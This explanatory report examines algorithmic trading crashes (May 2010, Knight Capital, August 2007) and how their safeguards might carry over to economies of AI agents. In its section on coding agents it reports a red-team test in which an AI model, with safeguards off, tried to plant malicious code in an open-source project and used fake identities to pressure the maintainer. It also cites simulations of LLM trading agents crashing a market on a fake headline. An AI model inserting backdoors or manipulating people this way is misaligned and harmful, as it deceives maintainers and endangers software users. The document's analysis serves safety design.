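# What algorithmic trading failures teach about economies of AI agents

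## How automated markets have failed, and what an economy of AI agents is

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets, deciding the timing, size and price of each order. These programs do a large part of the trading in shares and futures. Several times they have moved prices violently within minutes or nearly ruined the firm that ran them, and exchanges and regulators have responded with halts, trading limits, record-keeping duties and liability rules. AI agents are newer programs that run on large language models and can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Some now trade, shop and negotiate for their users. If large numbers of agents begin dealing with one another, some of the failures of automated markets may recur, so people who design safeguards for agents study the history of algorithmic trading.

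### Orders, liquidity and market makers

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept and waits in the book. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Suppose the book holds bids for 100 shares at $10.00 and another 100 at $9.90. A market order to sell 150 shares uses up the first bid and half of the second, so the last price falls 1%, to $9.90. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without a large change in price. One way to measure it is depth, the quantity of orders waiting near the current price. Much of the depth comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. They hold what they buy only until a longer-term buyer arrives, and they limit how much they hold. High-frequency traders do similar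 work much faster, often with no duty to stay in the market when conditions turn bad.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a steep fall in prices that lasts minutes and largely reverses. In the best-known one, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading US shares, fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered much of the loss to close 348 points down. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings at the end of that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary.

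The day had started with alarming news about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5% and liquidity was thinning. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was then worth a little over $50,000. The value of the orders waiting to buy it had dropped from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

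High-frequency traders and other intermediaries, long-term buyers, and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs sold the equivalent shares as they bought futures, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those few minutes, over a third of the total. Because the fund's program set its pace by trading volume, it now sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

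With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Orders waiting to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the safeguard works. The exchange sets a band around the price, 6 index points either way for the E-Mini, and pauses trading when a chain of triggered orders would carry the price outside it. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets a new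 starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied, and it soon began to climb. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

The fund's program kept selling during the recovery, until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold roughly 40,000, more than half of the total, after the low, at a faster rate than before and while prices were rising. Heavy selling therefore cannot fully explain the fall. There were more willing buyers during the rebound, when long-term buyers bought more than 110,000 contracts net, compared with about 50,000 during the fall.

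A separate crisis in individual stocks began at about 2:45. Many of the firms that supplied liquidity in these stocks had built automatic pauses into their systems, and falling prices triggered them at roughly the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and leave the firm holding half of a deal, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed quoting at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Customers' orders to sell at any price then matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder bids at absurdly low prices that market makers post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. Futures trading had resumed more than two minutes earlier, and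 futures prices were rising at the time.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares that changed hands traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large enough fall, were never triggered.

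Kirilenko and colleagues later studied records that identified every account trading the E-Mini on the day of the crash and the three days before it. The link between high-frequency traders' holdings and price movements was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, but the slower market makers' pattern changed. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. This fits an older theory that a market can crash without any bad news if a sudden sale exceeds what its intermediaries can hold. It also suggests that testing each high-frequency program by itself on a quiet day might well have found nothing wrong.

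People still disagree about how much the fund was to blame. Nanex, a market data firm, argues that the fund's program never sent orders that hit waiting bids, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do hit them. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who had placed large sell orders that day that he planned to cancel, and the futures regulator held him at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance. These disputes are mostly about what started the fall, and there is less disagreement about how liquidity drained away once prices were falling.

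### Three types of failure

In 2010 many programs reacted to each other. Each round of selling lowered the price or raised the volume, which triggered trades by other programs.

A simpler type of failure needs only one faulty program. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after faulty software sent a flood of unintended orders. Such a loss can occur even if every other program in the market behaves normally. Its size depends on how fast the faulty program acts and how long people take to find it and switch it off.

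Many programs can also react in the same way to the same signal, even if they ignore each other. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share prices dropped and recovered within minutes. Something similar can happen without fast machines. In 2000, a fake press release took $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a technology company, in 16 minutes (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026).

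Real events do not always fit one category. In August 2007 a number of quantitative hedge funds with similar holdings cut their positions over the same few days. They were all responding to the same losses in the same way, but their selling also caused losses for each other. On 24 August 2015 hundreds of automatic halts in individual securities left traders unsure what related funds were worth. Problems in one part of the market therefore distorted prices in another, which makes the event mostly like the 2010 crash. A related scheme, which Wang and Saxena attribute to a researcher named Ng, divides AI-driven flash crashes into herding, error-cascade and disinformation crashes. It largely overlaps with the division here, but disinformation describes where a signal comes from, and a true headline could send every program the same way just as easily as a false one.

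Wang and Saxena also produced two of these types with language models. They measured how three current models trade a single position, and all three sold all of it on one fake headline. They then put agents that decide the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate experiment without false news, 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%. The fake-headline result depends on the assumption that each agent sells everything in one order and that all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. Real agents that checked the news at different hours, or sold in pieces, would presumably do less damage, though it is hard to say from a simulation how much less.

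### Loop gain

When programs react to each other, the first shock can matter less than the strength of the reaction. Loop gain, written g, is the average size of the next round of reactions relative to the round that caused it. Say that a sale of $1 million pushes the price down enough to make other programs sell $500,000. Then g is 0.5. If the pattern holds, those sales cause another $250,000, then $125,000, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

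total effect = first shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = first shock / (1 − g)

for any g from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

| Loop gain g | Total sales after a first sale of $1 million | Rounds until a reaction is under 1% of the first sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 million | 7 |
| 0.9 | $10 million | 44 |
| 0.95 | $20 million | 90 |

Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the damage, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 11%. A market can therefore seem to cope well with shocks for a long time while being close to the point where it no longer does. Errors in measuring g also matter more near the top of the range. Someone who estimates g at 0.9, give or take 0.05, has to plan for a total anywhere between about 7 and 20 times the first shock. At g = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the cascade continues until something outside the formula ends it: the sellers have nothing left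 to sell, the price falls low enough to attract new buyers, or somebody halts the market.

The fund's program in 2010 had this kind of loop built in. The economics post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies the volume rule as the problem, because the first sales raised trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, as intermediaries resell it. The program then sells a further 9% of that volume, so g = 0.09 × m. If an intermediary buys the contract and sells it straight to a long-term buyer, m is 2, g is 0.18, and the program sells about 1.2 times what it otherwise would. If the contract goes through ten trades, g is 0.9, and at a little over eleven trades g reaches 1. The calculation simplifies the real market and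 leaves out the effect of falling prices, but the rapid reselling at 2:45 did raise m.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats g as fixed. In a crash, g usually rises because, as buyers withdraw, a sale of the same size moves the price further and sets off more selling. A value of g measured in a calm week will probably be too low for a crash.

Loop gain is also less useful for understanding the other two types of failure. A single runaway program can do enormous harm while g is close to zero. When many programs respond to the same false headline, the first shock is huge because it combines all their orders. A safeguard that only dampens reactions would act too late to stop that first shock, though it could still limit what follows.

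### What an agent economy is

An agent economy is a set of AI agents that exchange money, goods, services, data or tasks with one another on behalf of people or firms. An agent's deployer is the person or firm that puts it to work and for whom it acts. Agents usually reach a market through access providers, such as a broker, a payment network, an online marketplace or the company that supplies the underlying model.

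*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how AI agents might trade with each other. In one, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, so one assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it later spends on something its user wants more. In another, a robot pays a nearby robot to do a job, and the second robot first buys information from a third agent about whether the price is fair. Trades like these would be too small and too frequent for people to handle one by one.

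Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them or they grew up on their own as people adopted agents, and by how permeable they are. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the ordinary economy affect each other. A sealed agent economy would be safe for everyone outside it but useless, because the agents couldn't get anything done for their users. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate effort, the result will be unplanned and highly permeable, which in practice means agents taking part in the existing economy. No single company can seal it off, because permeability depends on what everyone else allows their agents to do. The researchers warn that in an unplanned, permeable agent economy, a collapse like the 2010 crash could spill over into the ordinary economy.

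### How far one exists in late 2026

The clearest numbers come from Robinhood, a US brokerage that serves mostly individual investors. In May 2026 it let technically minded customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The agents can follow a strategy with a set amount of money, without a human approving each trade. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, and *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) put the number at over 150,000 by late September. That same week Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who can choose from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can tell an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, or to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold.

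These accounts don't hold much money yet. On Robinhood's results call in October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, put the total at more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers hold on the platform. It averages roughly $1,700 for each of the 150,000 accounts, or less if the number of accounts grew in October. The Information found in July that customers were largely experimenting and that some seemed to want the agents mainly for research. Roberts also reports that agents are "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those were all trades, each account would be making about 200 a day, which is hard to believe of customers who are experimenting. The count probably includes requests for prices and other data.

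Other firms, including eToro and Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents. Whether this amounts to an agent economy is debatable. An agent that buys shares through a broker usually trades with a market maker's conventional program. Two agents may trade with each other through the order book, but neither would have any sign that the other is an agent. For now this looks more like algorithmic trading with a new group of users, although the new users share a small number of models.

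Professional firms have been more cautious about giving AI autonomy, though not about using AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described large US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. Two articles from November still suggest caution. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy. The human traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for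 a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. They have an interest in saying so, but their view is consistent with the survey.

Agents would most obviously deal with each other in shopping, with one acting for the customer and another for the merchant. Breeden said that, as of June, consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, and a person still made the purchase. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the purchase too, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge and let it pay.

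## Checking whether an agent economy resembles a financial market

Financial safeguards depend on specific features of their markets. For example, a rule that pauses trading after a steep fall works only if there is a price to monitor and someone with the power to pause trading for everyone. A designer has to check whether an agent economy has both before using the rule there.

It makes sense to check one safeguard at a time, because most agent economies will resemble a market in some ways and not in others. The first step is to write down what the agents exchange and which failure the safeguard should prevent. The second is to mark which of the six conditions below the safeguard needs. If the economy lacks one of those, the options are to look for a substitute and test it, or to drop the safeguard.

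### Six conditions

A public price is the easiest condition to check. The test is whether two agents who ask for the latest price of a standard item at the same moment get the same answer. If every deal is negotiated privately over a slightly different item, there is no shared price to trigger a price-based halt, and nobody can calculate an agent's losses from minute to minute. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes other triggers, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or the rate at which agents create new tools. An operator could measure all of these, but would not have a long record of normal levels for comparison.

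Somebody also needs an estimate of fair value and a way to profit when the price is wrong. Kirilenko and colleagues found that opportunistic traders took on the excess contracts in 2010, but only at a much lower price. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, halving the number of traders who buy on value deepened a crash from 9.2% to 18.4%, even without any AI agents.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes a 2011 case in which two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology book. One program charged 0.9963 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each daily round multiplied the price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.266, so it doubled roughly every three days and eventually passed $23 million. Both sellers were on one site, and their rules never changed. Anyone could see that the price was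 absurd, but neither program checked it against the book's value. A third seller with an ordinarily priced copy would have stopped the rise.

One way to test for this condition is to ask a few knowledgeable people to value the item without seeing its current price. If their answers differ by a factor of ten, a steep fall may not attract buyers, because nobody will be sure the item has become cheap. A pause would then achieve less, since it is meant largely to give buyers time to arrive.

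The next condition is a venue that every order passes through. This can be checked by sampling finished deals from the agents' own logs and looking for each one in the venue's records. An SEC speaker said in October 2010 that investigators had gathered all the relevant E-Mini data in a few weeks because the contract trades on a single market. The full order book also let them see that the total number of waiting orders shrank while the number close to the current price stayed steady for most of the day. Data from the wider market were harder to collect. In their preliminary report, the SEC and CFTC (2010) described data collection across firms, products and venues as neither standardised nor fully automated. Collecting data from agent economies could be harder still because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, there may be nobody who can see the state of the whole system when agents belong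 to many users and organisations.

Exchanges also register their members, so they can limit, fine or expel a particular firm. To check whether an agent economy can do the same, a designer can pick some agents at random and try to name the person or firm responsible for each, then try to open a second account under another name. If that succeeds, a deployer could get around a spending cap of $1,000 per account by opening a hundred accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a study of AI agent marketplaces, treats coordinated fraud with fake identities as a threat to the whole marketplace, alongside destructive price spirals.

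Most other settings have no register. Chiodo and Müller note that no comprehensive list of deployed algorithms exists, and that even deployers who look may not find out what else is running alongside their own. They argue that a partial register would help more than one might expect. If a share p of systems registers, then in about (1 − p)² of the pairs that could interact, neither side has registered. Registering 10% of systems would leave 81% of pairs completely hidden, and registering 70% would leave 9%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it counts every pair equally and assumes that knowing about one side is enough. The deployers most likely to cause trouble are also presumably the least likely to register.

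Safeguards that rely on testing also depend on programs staying the same between releases. A learning agent's behaviour changes after deployment through new training, memory or feedback. An agent can also change when its provider updates the model. Checking for this involves listing everything that could alter the agent's behaviour without a new release, then giving it the same test situations a few weeks apart. Memory is easy to overlook. Wang and Saxena found that four of the seven trading systems whose published code they examined save material for later use without validating it.

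An agent's test results can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) explains that each agent's learning changes the environment the others face. It describes experimental markets, built by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, in which learning traders moved the prices they were learning from, and each trader's adaptation added noise to the signals the others used. Retesting only the agents that have changed would miss the outdated results of those that haven't.

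The last condition is that transactions settle some time after they are agreed. Buyers and sellers of US shares exchange the money and the shares one business day after agreeing a trade. A similar delay gave exchanges time to cancel the most extreme trades of the 2010 crash. The check for an agent economy is how long somebody other than the agent can still cancel an action, and who has the authority to do it. If nobody can cancel it, the safeguard has to work before the agent acts.

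These conditions tend to fail together. Things that have no price usually have no agreed estimate of value, and there may be nobody to register members or cancel trades when there is no central exchange. Agent economies can therefore differ from financial markets in three main ways: the agents may learn after deployment, they may exchange things that have no price, and they may have no central exchange. Not every agent economy differs in all three ways. For example, the agents that Robinhood's customers connect may learn, but they trade publicly priced shares through a broker that knows its customers, so most existing safeguards can still work.

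### Ratings of seven domains

Wang and Saxena take a different approach, rating AI agents in seven domains on six properties that make a compromised agent more costly.

| Domain | Irreversible actions | Outsiders write its inputs | Speed of harm | Effect on other actors | Harm hard to notice | Safety depends on the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | High | High | High | High | High | High |
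| Cryptocurrency | High | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Software engineering | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Healthcare | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Payments and commerce | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Law | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Scientific laboratories | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

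The ratings are Wang and Saxena's own judgements. They give a reason for each one but didn't measure the properties on a common scale. They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted this part of the paper under their direction. Trading is the only domain rated high on all six properties, partly because Wang and Saxena chose properties that make trading agents dangerous. If they had started from healthcare, they might have included physical injury and ranked trading lower.

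The rating for irreversible trades also seems to conflict with the idea that transactions settle later. Wang and Saxena base the rating on the claim that an order settles before any person reviews it. That isn't literally true of US shares, but a trader can't rely on an exchange to cancel a mistake, as Knight Capital's loss shows. An action can be final for the agent that took it even if the venue can still undo it.

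The last column is probably the most useful to a designer. An agent making payments reads plenty of text written by strangers, but transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply to every payer, and an agent can't bypass them by persuasion. Software agents often have no comparable safeguards. Wang and Saxena also use the ratings to decide which safeguard should come first. Where harm happens quickly, they recommend a block that doesn't wait for the model to reason. For inputs written by outsiders, they would first track where information came from and keep it separate from instructions. Where agents strongly affect each other, they would limit the channels between them. This advice would still hold if a few of the ratings changed.

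### Whether people can interpret an agent's decisions

Some safeguards need a person to understand why an agent acted. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may be unable to do this, even in principle.

Brunnermeier starts from the familiar problem of asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other doesn't. Two traders may disagree about whether a central bank will raise interest rates, but they both know what a rise is, so they can discuss it, write contracts about it and check afterwards who was right. He describes a deeper problem, which he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of it is systematically wrong. AI models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they may predict people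 well, but people may have no way to translate a model's decision rule into concepts they know. Asking the model to explain itself only produces another output, which may not describe how it reached the decision.

Brunnermeier's main example comes from Go, a board game. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, but the move later helped the program win. The asymmetry disappeared once the experts eventually worked out the logic of the move.

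His argument requires an agent that understands people well and adapts strategically to them. Opacity alone is not enough. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody could explain its mechanism until 1971, but doctors could still rely on studies of its effects. An agent might change its behaviour because someone is studying it, which a drug doesn't do. The argument also doesn't cover an erratic agent that understands nothing, or two agents that can't understand each other.

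If such agents dominated a market, Brunnermeier expects several safeguards to weaken. People who couldn't tell why a price had fallen would be reluctant to buy. Agents might deliberately trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or prepare positions for the auction that follows it. A person approving a trade they couldn't understand would take on legal responsibility without gaining control. His proposals include separate markets for fast AI trading and slower human trading. He presents the scenario as extreme, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

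One reply is that people have never fully understood markets or each other. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, makes this point in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, his slides for the same meeting. He asks whether people are really less prone to unexplained behaviour than AI, and whether AI makes the problem different in kind. Finance already deals with unexplained behaviour by requiring capital, collateral and margin, which are funds or assets held to cover possible losses, and none of these requires anyone to know why a trader did something.

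Conventional trading programs were also hard to follow. An article on ScienceNordic, a research news site, describes managers who struggled to track which algorithms their traders were developing and how the firm's systems interacted. Those systems could even trade against each other. The official account of the 2010 crash is still disputed, even though people wrote the rules for most of the programs involved.

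Being unable to explain one program is a different problem from being unable to predict how a large number of programs will interact. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews in the finance industry. In older systems, traders and developers wrote all the trading rules themselves. A machine-learning system develops its own rules, and its makers may be unable to explain them. At one hedge fund, senior managers refused to trade with a model because nobody could say where its predictions came from, even though it had done well on ten years of past data and was the best its developer's team had built. *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading* (Borch, 2022) found a similar lack of understanding in a larger set of 213 interviews, and linked some of these systems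 to new risks when market conditions change dramatically.

Rajan's reply is therefore persuasive about whole markets but weaker about individual programs. Investigators could trace Knight's flood of orders to old code that had become active again on one server. With an AI agent, they might recover every input and output and still find no written rule that explains the decision. The hedge fund could also refuse to use its opaque model, but a deployer in an agent economy can't stop its counterparties from using opaque agents. Brunnermeier's stronger claim, that agents will understand people and markets well enough to exploit them systematically, remains mostly a forecast. A single move in Go is limited evidence for it, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

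It is worth asking whether each safeguard requires somebody to understand the agent's reasons. A spending cap or a deposit against losses works without that understanding, but human approval often doesn't, and a rule against intentional manipulation is hard to enforce if nobody can establish what an agent intended.

### Two cases

Suppose several hundred firms use agents to rent computing time by the hour on one marketplace. In a second case, coding agents from many firms pass tasks and software to each other without charging. Both cases are simplified, but they differ greatly in how closely they resemble a financial market.

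| Condition | Agents buying computing time | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public price | Yes, for each type of machine | No |
| Estimate of fair value | Roughly, from running costs and rival providers' prices | No; tests can show that software works but may miss a hidden flaw |
| Single venue | Yes, for these purchases | No; work moves through messages, code repositories and package registries |
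| Registered members | Yes, if the marketplace verifies who is paying | Partly; many sites have accounts, but one party may hold several |
| Programs fixed between releases | Not if the agents learn | Not if the agents learn, and they also change software that other agents use |
| Later settlement | The marketplace can refund money but can't recover used hours | Firms can withdraw software, but not a leaked password |

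Much of the financial record applies to the computing marketplace. The operator can see every purchase, limit each customer and pause new orders. It can also estimate loop gain. If a failure at another provider brings in 1,000 extra hours of demand for computing, and the resulting price rise makes other agents book 600 hours early in case the price rises further, the loop gain is 0.6. If the pattern continues, total extra demand reaches 1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or 2,500 hours.

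Machine time still differs from shares in important ways. Nobody can store an unused hour and sell it during a shortage, so traders have fewer ways to steady the price. A trading halt should probably stop new purchases while leaving rented machines running, or it could cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. Records from one marketplace are also incomplete. In a fictional scenario in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, agents rush to rent servers after a large provider fails, and agents at other providers mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. The marketplace's records would show the rush but might not show its cause.

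For the coding agents, price changes can't trigger a halt, and no bargain hunters will step in to stop a cascade. Loop gain can still be useful if it counts tasks instead of sales. If each task leads agents to create 0.9 more on average, one initial task eventually becomes an average of ten, counting the first. Harm can also spread without a burst of activity, because other developers and their agents reuse the software, and a subtle backdoor (a hidden way into a system) can look like ordinary code.

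Registration is also a practical problem here. Brunnermeier describes a UK AI Security Institute test run with internet access and with the provider's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. A limit on each account would not have dealt with those identities, but a person reviewing the code stopped the attempt.

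Knight Capital's failure is the closest financial precedent for the coding agents. A hard limit (a cap enforced by software outside the model) doesn't need a price to restrict how many tasks an agent creates or packages it publishes. The five-second pause in 2010 is a much poorer guide because it relied on a public price, a single exchange and buyers willing to return.

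## Measuring how alike the agents are

An agent economy can meet all six conditions above and still be fragile if its agents tend to act at the same time. Limits on individual agents help less here, because a thousand agents can each stay within a sensible limit and still overwhelm a market by selling together. Several large hedge funds ran into this problem in August 2007, when hardly anyone knew how similar their holdings had become.

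### The quant quake of August 2007

The funds used statistical models to manage positions in several hundred companies' shares at a time. They bought some shares and sold others short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Many kept the two sides equal in value, which made them market-neutral. If every share fell by 2%, the gain on the short side would cancel the loss on the other. In the week of 6 August, some of the most successful funds reported record losses. According to press reports at the time, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by the 8th, Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

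Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple stand-in strategy using actual share prices. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, taking larger positions in the shares furthest from the average. The strategy makes money when these moves reverse and loses when they continue for days, which can happen when somebody is selling a large portfolio. Heavy losses are therefore a sign that such a sale is under way.

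| Day | Test strategy | With 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on how much the strategy's returns varied in 2006, but the strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week. The right-hand column assumes $8 of positions, long and short combined, for every $1 of the fund's own money. This is closer to what real funds went through, because many borrowed heavily. With that much leverage, a fund that kept its positions from Tuesday to Friday would have lost about 7%. If it had halved them on Thursday evening, it would have lost about 16%, because it would have missed half of Friday's rebound.

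Little of this was visible in the overall market at first. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, then fell 2.95% on Thursday. To close a market-neutral portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has shorted. Suppose these trades push one share down 3% and another up 3%. An index that holds both equally doesn't move, but a fund with $100 in the first and a $100 short position in the second loses $6.

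The funds had come to hold similar portfolios without agreeing to. Their models drew on the same historical data and so found the same patterns, such as the tendency of shares that are cheap relative to company earnings to do better than expensive ones. Many funds also used the same few commercial risk models, from firms such as MSCI/BARRA and Northfield. As more money followed these patterns, the profits shrank. The test strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds probably borrowed more to make up the difference.

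Crowding can be dangerous even if the patterns aren't real. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. If one large fund abandoned it quickly, everyone else using it would lose money.

### What the researchers measured and what they inferred

Khandani and Lo call their explanation the unwind hypothesis. A large fund or a bank's trading desk had probably lost money on mortgage-related investments. It needed cash, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral, and shares were the easiest thing to sell. Its sales moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. Those funds hit their own loss limits, or their lenders' limits, and sold too, which caused further losses. By Friday either the selling had ended or new buyers had noticed the bargains.

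Nobody outside the firms has confirmed who sold first or why. The measured facts are the returns of the simulated portfolios, the movements of the indices and the volume of trading. Friday's rebound is good evidence that the losses came from a rushed sale, since bad news about the companies would have affected prices for longer. It is much weaker evidence of what forced the sale.

Khandani and Lo's follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), used more detailed data to test the idea another way. It ranked the shares in the S&P 1500 on five well-known measures, three of cheapness and two of momentum. If funds were closing portfolios built on these measures, the shares at the extremes of each ranking should have traded unusually heavily, and they did. In early August the rankings explained more than 10% of the variation in trading between shares, compared with never more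 than 5% before July. A simple market-making strategy also lost money that week but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo infer that the selling had begun in July, and that it did so much damage in August partly because market makers pulled back starting on the 8th.

Both papers call their conclusions tentative, and the authors changed their minds on one point. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even those directly involved might not have seen the wider situation. Each fund could examine its own positions and past losses, but these would not have shown how many other funds were about to sell the same shares.

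### The effective number of independent agents

A designer of an agent economy would want to know this before a crisis. One useful measure is the effective number of independent agents: how many fully independent decision-makers would produce the same combined variation as the correlated agents actually present. Suppose there are n agents whose decisions vary by similar amounts, and the average correlation between two of them is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then

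effective number N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

N equals n when ρ is 0, and it equals 1 when ρ is 1, however many agents there are. For values in between, N approaches 1/ρ as the population grows. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents count as about nine, and a million count as ten.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies this to AI agents that manage people's investments. For a very large number of clients the formula becomes

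N = 1 / [(1 − h)(r + (1 − r)H)].

H measures how concentrated the model providers are. It is the sum of their squared market shares, which equals the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider. The term r is the share of the variation in models' views that is common to all providers, and h is the share of the variation in an agent's view that comes from its own client's circumstances.

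The formula comes from the correlation between two agents' views. If the agents share a provider, everything except the personal part of their views moves together, so the correlation is 1 − h. If they use different providers, only the common part moves together, so the correlation is (1 − h)r. The first case has probability H and the second 1 − H, and weighting the correlations by these probabilities gives the expression in the denominator.

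In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With r = 0.48 and h = 0.4, the inner bracket is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or 0.823. Multiplying by 1 − h, or 0.6, gives 0.494, so N is about 2.0. Taken together, millions of clients' agents would then vary as much as two independent investors. If very many providers shared the market equally, H would be close to 0 and N would be only 1 / (0.6 × 0.48), or about 3.5.

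| How the market is divided | H | N with r = 0.48, h = 0.4 | N if r rises to 0.78 | N if h rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Business spending on models, December 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Perfectly spread | 0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 10.4 |

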